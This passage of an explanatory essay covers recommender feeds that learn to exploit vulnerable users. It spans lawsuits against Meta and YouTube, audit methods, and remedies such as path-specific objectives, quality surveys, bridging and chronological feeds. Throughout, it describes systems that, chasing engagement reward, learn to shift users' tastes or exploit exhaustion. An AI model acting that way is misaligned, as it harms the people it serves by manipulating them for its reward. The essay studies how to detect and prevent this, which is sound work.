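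The proposal would go further on personalisation. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes new safeguards against profiling and targeting that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, especially those due to age or other characteristics. How well these safeguards would work against software that finds vulnerable people by itself will depend on the final wording. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

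### Two American juries

European regulators act before or instead of a trial, while American plaintiffs have sued platforms over harm that has already occurred. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent.

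Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require an intention to harm. In principle, a jury could find the first midnight company negligent for never having looked at its logs. But the plaintiff in this case alleged that Meta and Google had intentionally created features to keep young users engaged for long periods, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, and her lawyer said the companies had knowingly encouraged excessive use. The verdict therefore doesn't settle what a company owes people its software exploited without anyone's knowledge.

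The trial also largely left out what the software had learned to recommend. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. On 9 June she denied the companies a new trial, and both said they would appeal. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Endless scrolling and notifications can do harm whatever the content is. But a feed that learns to show dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder harms her through content, so Section 230 might make her case harder to win.

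A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about the safety of its platforms for young users. The $375 million penalty is the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The state used internal documents and former employees' testimony to argue that Meta knew about the risks while presenting its services as safer than they were. This case is closer to that of the second midnight company, but Meta was also accused of misleading its customers.

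In the second phase of the case, the state claimed that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an old legal category for things that endanger public health or safety, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) quotes him comparing Meta's harm to children with pollution from a factory. The comparison suits unintended harm well because a factory owner seldom wants to pollute the air, but the neighbours can still demand that he stop.

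Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. For five years, Meta must also limit how much teenagers use Facebook and Instagram each month, restrict notifications and prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children. But he concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay (KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026)). The order therefore limits some effects of what Meta's ranking algorithm has learned without changing the algorithm itself.

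Meta said it would appeal both this ruling and the March verdict, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeals to take months or years. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a later New Mexico ruling requires Meta to pay $25 billion over what it told the public about data privacy. That ruling is not about addictive design.

The appeals matter for much more than these sums, because more than 3,300 similar cases are pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. The two judges also appear to disagree about Section 230. Kuhl held that it doesn't cover design choices, while Biedscheid treated it as one of the obstacles to changing such features. They were answering different questions, since she was upholding damages for past harm and he was deciding what Meta must do in future. Still, a higher court may have to decide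 how to distinguish design from content.

### Is a feed a form of speech?

Meta says that the Los Angeles plaintiff's theory improperly circumvents the First Amendment. Critics of these lawsuits compare a platform to a newspaper, whose editors decide what goes on the front page and in what order. They argue that punishing a newspaper for being too hard to put down would mean punishing it for what it published. They also argue that a platform's design can't be separated from its content, because the posts are what keep people scrolling, and nobody would keep scrolling through an endless feed of blank pages.

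Critics of platform liability also fear that platforms, to avoid being sued, might remove anything that could upset a vulnerable viewer, including videos about recovering from an eating disorder, which some patients find helpful. Most of this material is lawful, and people have a right to publish and see it.

Software that only follows users' behaviour is less like an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice and arrangement of posts under its own standards as protected expression, but the majority expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users act online. A company can better defend itself against a charge of manipulation if it says nobody chose what its feed showed to tired people, but it will then find it harder to claim that the feed expressed its editorial judgement.

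## How exploitation can be detected and reduced

Reading a system's code is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to exploit people, because nobody programmed it to. Investigators instead have to compare what the system shows to different people, or what happens to similar people who see different rankings.

### Test accounts with the same past

Two test accounts seldom have the same history, because each video they watch affects what they see next. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem on TikTok's mobile app by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then sent matching data from new accounts. Four clones of an account that liked cooking videos received about as many of them as the original did. The team could then have one clone skip cooking videos and another mark them "Not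 Interested", and compare the feeds. Because TikTok's recommendations are partly random even for identical histories, the team ran the main experiment five times for each topic.

Scripted audit accounts behave nothing like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues used a language model to run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 American election. Each account had one of 14 personas, which the researchers based on census data and a survey of political types, and the model decided which posts that persona would like or ignore. This makes the accounts' behaviour more varied, but the model's guesses are not evidence of how a real person, such as a grieving man, would scroll.

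Platforms may also treat test accounts differently from real users' accounts. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, data obtained under EU privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may ignore test accounts' explicit actions in some situations. If an audit finds that likes have no effect, that result may therefore apply only to the test accounts and not to real users.

### Histories that users donate

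EU law also lets people request their data from a platform and pass it on to researchers, who can then link real viewing histories to surveys. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classified 27 per cent as very likely addicted. It invited all 1,590 to donate their data, but only 430 signed up, and 203 of those didn't follow through, probably mostly because of privacy concerns. That left 227 people, or 14 per cent of those surveyed.

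People who donate their viewing histories may differ from those who don't. If addicted users were half as likely to donate as others, they would make up only about 16 per cent of the donors. The histories also don't show what a person would have watched with a different feed, so researchers can't use them to separate the system's influence from the person's own taste.

### Experiments inside and on top of a platform

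Random assignment solves that problem. A company can change the ranking for millions of users without recruiting anyone, as an Indian video platform did for *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025). But the company has to agree to the experiment, and few companies want outsiders to measure the harm their platforms do.

Researchers can also experiment without the company's permission by using a browser extension to reorder the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method, and Stray and colleagues used it for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their extension received only the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had selected from a much larger pool. Researchers can add their own posts, but they can't see what the platform's system would have picked with a different objective. The extension also worked only on computers,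 while people mostly use social media on their phones.

### Comparing vulnerable people with everyone else

An experiment can miss serious harm if it reports only averages. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) that an average change of 1 per cent across all users may come from a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them.

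Suppose a new ranking harms only the 2 per cent of users who have an eating disorder. Averaged over all users, the harm looks one-fiftieth as large. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an experiment on the general public would need about 2,500 times as many people as one that recruited only patients. Analysing the patients separately within the public experiment would reduce this to fifty times as many.

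Even if the two groups see different things, the reason may be that they behave differently. Morosini and colleagues separate the two by giving accounts with the same persona different visible attributes, such as age. The effect of the attribute is

E[Y | attribute s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | attribute s₀, behaviour π],

where Y could be the share of toxic posts in the feed. On X, changing the age, gender or location that an account displayed made little difference on average. For particular personas, statistically significant differences appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, but in varying directions.

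This design is better suited to detecting discrimination than exploitation. A feed can detect that a woman is exhausted from how she scrolls, so an audit that holds behaviour constant removes the signal the system uses. To detect exploitation, auditors should keep the profile the same and vary behaviour that goes with a vulnerability, such as lingering on videos about despair. They would still have to show that the resulting feed leaves real people worse off, which requires data on people with known conditions. Strümke and colleagues consider such data too dangerous to collect.

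### Drawing the path to the reward

Engineers can also look for a reason to exploit people before they release a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, like the one for the midnight feeds, and trace every path from the system's choice to its reward. For a video feed, one path leads straight from the recommendation to the click. Another runs

recommendation → user's later tastes → later clicks.

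A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a user's tastes if controlling them would be a way to earn reward. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), this is possible only if the system's actions can affect her tastes and her tastes can affect its reward. As Kasirzadeh and Evans put it, the system needs both the ability to influence her and a motive for doing so.

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. In the earlier example of items A and B, the system gained clicks over ten showings because each showing of B raised the viewer's chance of clicking on it by 0.1. If each showing raised the chance by only 0.01, the diagram would be the same, but B would earn 5.45 clicks to A's 6.0, and the system would gain nothing by changing her.

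*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) discusses how to remove a feed's incentive to change its users' opinions. A feed can hardly avoid affecting its users, but engineers can reward it for the clicks it would get if each user's opinions had stayed the same. The system would still gain by finding videos a user likes, but changing the user's tastes would no longer increase its reward.

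According to the same paper, this achieves little if another variable acts as a stand-in. Suppose engineers remove any benefit a feed gets from making people tired, but still reward it for keeping them online after midnight. Since the two nearly always go together, the feed would probably behave much as before.

### Rewards that ignore the change in the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Training normally scores an action a by the reward that follows, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate state Z. A path-specific objective instead uses

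score(a) = E[ R(a, Z as it would be under a default action) ].

If the default is that the viewer's tastes stay the same, A scores higher than B, so the system shows A. Carroll and colleagues' penalty lowers a system's score for changing people, whereas a path-specific objective only leaves the results of the change out of the score.

The engineers have to say which parts of a person are delicate, though not which tastes are good. They also have to say how the delicate parts would have developed by default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate that.

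| Default | What the engineers need to know |
|---|---|
| A trusted policy, such as random recommendations | How people would change under that policy |
| A rule for how the state develops by itself | How people change without the system's influence |
| The state at the start | The starting state, and that it would have changed little |

The last option may be good enough for musical taste over an hour, but it would be badly wrong for tiredness at midnight, because people get sleepier whatever they watch. Experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step either, so engineers need a simulation or strong assumptions.

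Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. All three defaults slowed the change in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The interests still shifted, as they did even under random recommendations, because in the simulation people come to like what they see. The method makes a system safe only if the system's accidental influence is mostly harmless.

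Another of their examples shows a limit that matters more for exploitation, which is that the method removes the incentive to create a vulnerability but not the incentive to use one that already exists. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a man is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point, because its score is calculated as if the man were still there. But if he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want. A feed trained this way would have no incentive to exhaust anyone, but it would still gain from a viewer who was already exhausted when she opened the app.

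### Asking people about what they saw

Several remedies have been tested on real platforms. One is to rank posts by more than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, five of which already surveyed users about individual posts. A company asks a few people whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds those predictions to the ranking score.

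In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. It later trained a model on posts that people dismissed. Using this model in the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent.

Ranking for quality can reduce use at first but increase it later. Facebook removed several quality scores, such as its measure of clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising. Cunningham and colleagues give no revenue figures for these changes.

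Surveys have their own faults. On one platform, the correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.2, so the predictions explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, and most people choose four or five on a five-point scale. Surveys also can't detect a harm that the person has come to approve of. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, for example, he will say they were worth his time.

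### Favouring approval across group lines

A system can also favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested bridging most thoroughly. Of its five rankings, "Diverse Approval" was the closest to bridging. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The estimated effect was a reduction in hostility, but it wasn't statistically significant. Neither was the effect of a ranking that only moved constructive posts up. A version that also moved toxic posts down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding news from reliable sources, which isn't bridging, reduced it by 0.044.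 Taken together, the five rankings also raised people's trust in others by 1.7 points out of 100.

With the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers conclude that such rankings need not conflict with the platforms' business, though they measured time, not revenue. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

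A platform-wide change might have a larger effect, because politicians and publishers would adapt to it. But bridging addresses only hostility between groups. It would not protect someone with anorexia from a dieting video that both Republicans and Democrats enjoy.

### Caps and missing signals

A cap limits how much of one kind of material a person sees. In the earlier calculation, a cap of 20 dieting videos a week would remove 30 from the feed of the viewer who lingered on them and none from that of the viewer who ignored them, so the platform would lose viewing time only from people whose feeds were the most repetitive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 account of a similar change to YouTube's recommender, which was meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it, but they give no figures for its effects.

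A platform has to recognise sensitive content before it can limit it, and Meta's screening tools missed nearly all such content in the company's study of teenagers. A cap on every topic wouldn't need these tools, but it would also limit harmless content, such as recipes shown to a keen cook.

Engineers could withhold from the algorithm signals that reveal a weakness, such as the time of night or a pause on a distressing video. Cunningham and colleagues' review contains no field test of this, so the effects on harm, use and revenue are unknown. Deleting age or gender from the data would probably change little, judging by the small average effects on X. A system can also use other signals as substitutes, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with favourite colours.

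Dropping viewing time as a signal, as the European Commission suggested to TikTok, would be harder to circumvent. But other signals would then count for more, and some of them are worse. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012. When it added watch time, clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run.

### Limits that users set themselves

The daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut phone use by 16 per cent, but the researchers had guided people through setting them. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use the controls that affect ranking. Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to switch this on, while 35 per cent kept them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through changes such as making them easier to find.

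TikTok's "Not Interested" button works well, but it is hidden behind a long press on the video or in the "Share" menu. In a test by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. The share fell to 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and to 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed the button, about the same as for an account with no history.

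The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. After 200 videos of skipping, these accounts received significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Such relapses were less common after use of the button. Responding to renewed interest is useful when the topic is cooking, but a recovering gambler who watches betting videos one evening may then be shown more of them, despite having avoided them for weeks.

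Pauses that the platform proposes can also fail because the system learns from people's responses to them, as happened with the Chinese sleep reminders. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend judging such campaigns by their long-term effect on the whole system. A company could also keep the responses out of its training data. Neither Luo's team nor Kaplan's measured revenue.

### Feeds without profiling

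The most drastic remedy is to stop personalising the feed. Kalra's experiment covered 8 million users of an Indian video platform, given the pseudonym TipTop, and replaced the personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million of them. The other experiments in the table, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, used feeds that were at least partly chronological.

| Platform and feed | Change in use | Change in harmful content |
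|---|---|---|
| TipTop, random | Time down 35% | Number of toxic posts seen down 27% |
| Facebook, chronological | Time down 20% | Share of untrustworthy content up 70% |
| Instagram, chronological | Time down 10% | Share of untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, chronological | Posts seen down 38% | Share of "marginally abusive" posts up 8% |

The last column mixes numbers and shares, which can move in opposite directions. A slightly larger share of the posts Twitter users saw was abusive, but they saw far fewer posts, so the number of abusive posts they saw fell by about a third. On Facebook, if the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent there, they would have seen about 36 per cent more untrustworthy content than before. The ranked feeds on these platforms filtered out some bad material, and a chronological feed removes part of that protection.

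With a random feed, TipTop users who had seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many, but those who had seen the least saw 13 a month instead of 10. A random feed could therefore be worse for someone who has trained her feed to avoid dieting videos. Users were also 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. The heaviest viewers of such posts spent more time on other apps, so some of the harm may only have moved there.

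Kalra also estimates that for every rupee of advertising revenue the platform lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Since the average user saw about five fewer a month, the monthly loss was roughly two rupees per user. That is a small sum, but a company with 200 million users would lose about 400 million rupees a month, and would be unlikely to accept this unless its competitors had to do the same.

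KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts on recommender systems, recommends ranking feeds for long-term value to users and argues that chronological feeds are not the only alternative to today's. The results in the table support that view, provided someone can measure long-term value.

### Does every new measure become a target?

Critics of this approach can point to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", a measure that sounded healthier but that publishers and political parties learned to score well on by starting arguments. By Goodhart's law, the same should happen to surveys, bridging scores and any other replacement.

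One argument is that some measures are harder to improve through exploitation than others. A reminder from a video app at half past midnight increases viewing that night. It is less likely to increase the share of people who say the next morning that they were glad they watched, and it may lead more of them to set a daily limit or delete the app within a year. In most cases, the easiest way to do well on all of these measures is to show people something they value.

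The results from Facebook and YouTube support this, since in both cases the short-term measure favoured worse content and the longer-term one didn't. Companies also have their own reason to use longer-term measures. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) says that their leaders care most about keeping users over the long run and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to do so.

Long-run use is a poor safeguard by itself because addicted people also keep using the platform. If a system changes what people want, next-morning survey results and retention may both improve. Measures from outside the platform, such as sleep or symptoms, would be harder to improve this way, but they are expensive to collect, and most ranking changes affect well-being too little for an ordinary experiment to detect.

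How a company combines its measures also matters. Suppose a change raises viewing by 8 per cent and lowers next-morning satisfaction by 3 per cent. If satisfaction counts double, the total is still 8 − 6 = +2, and the change goes ahead. A rule that no measure may get worse would stop it. But if each of five independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, that rule would also reject about 23 per cent of harmless changes. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which can be too soon for slow measures. At that point, the results for Facebook's users without the quality scores would still have looked like a success.
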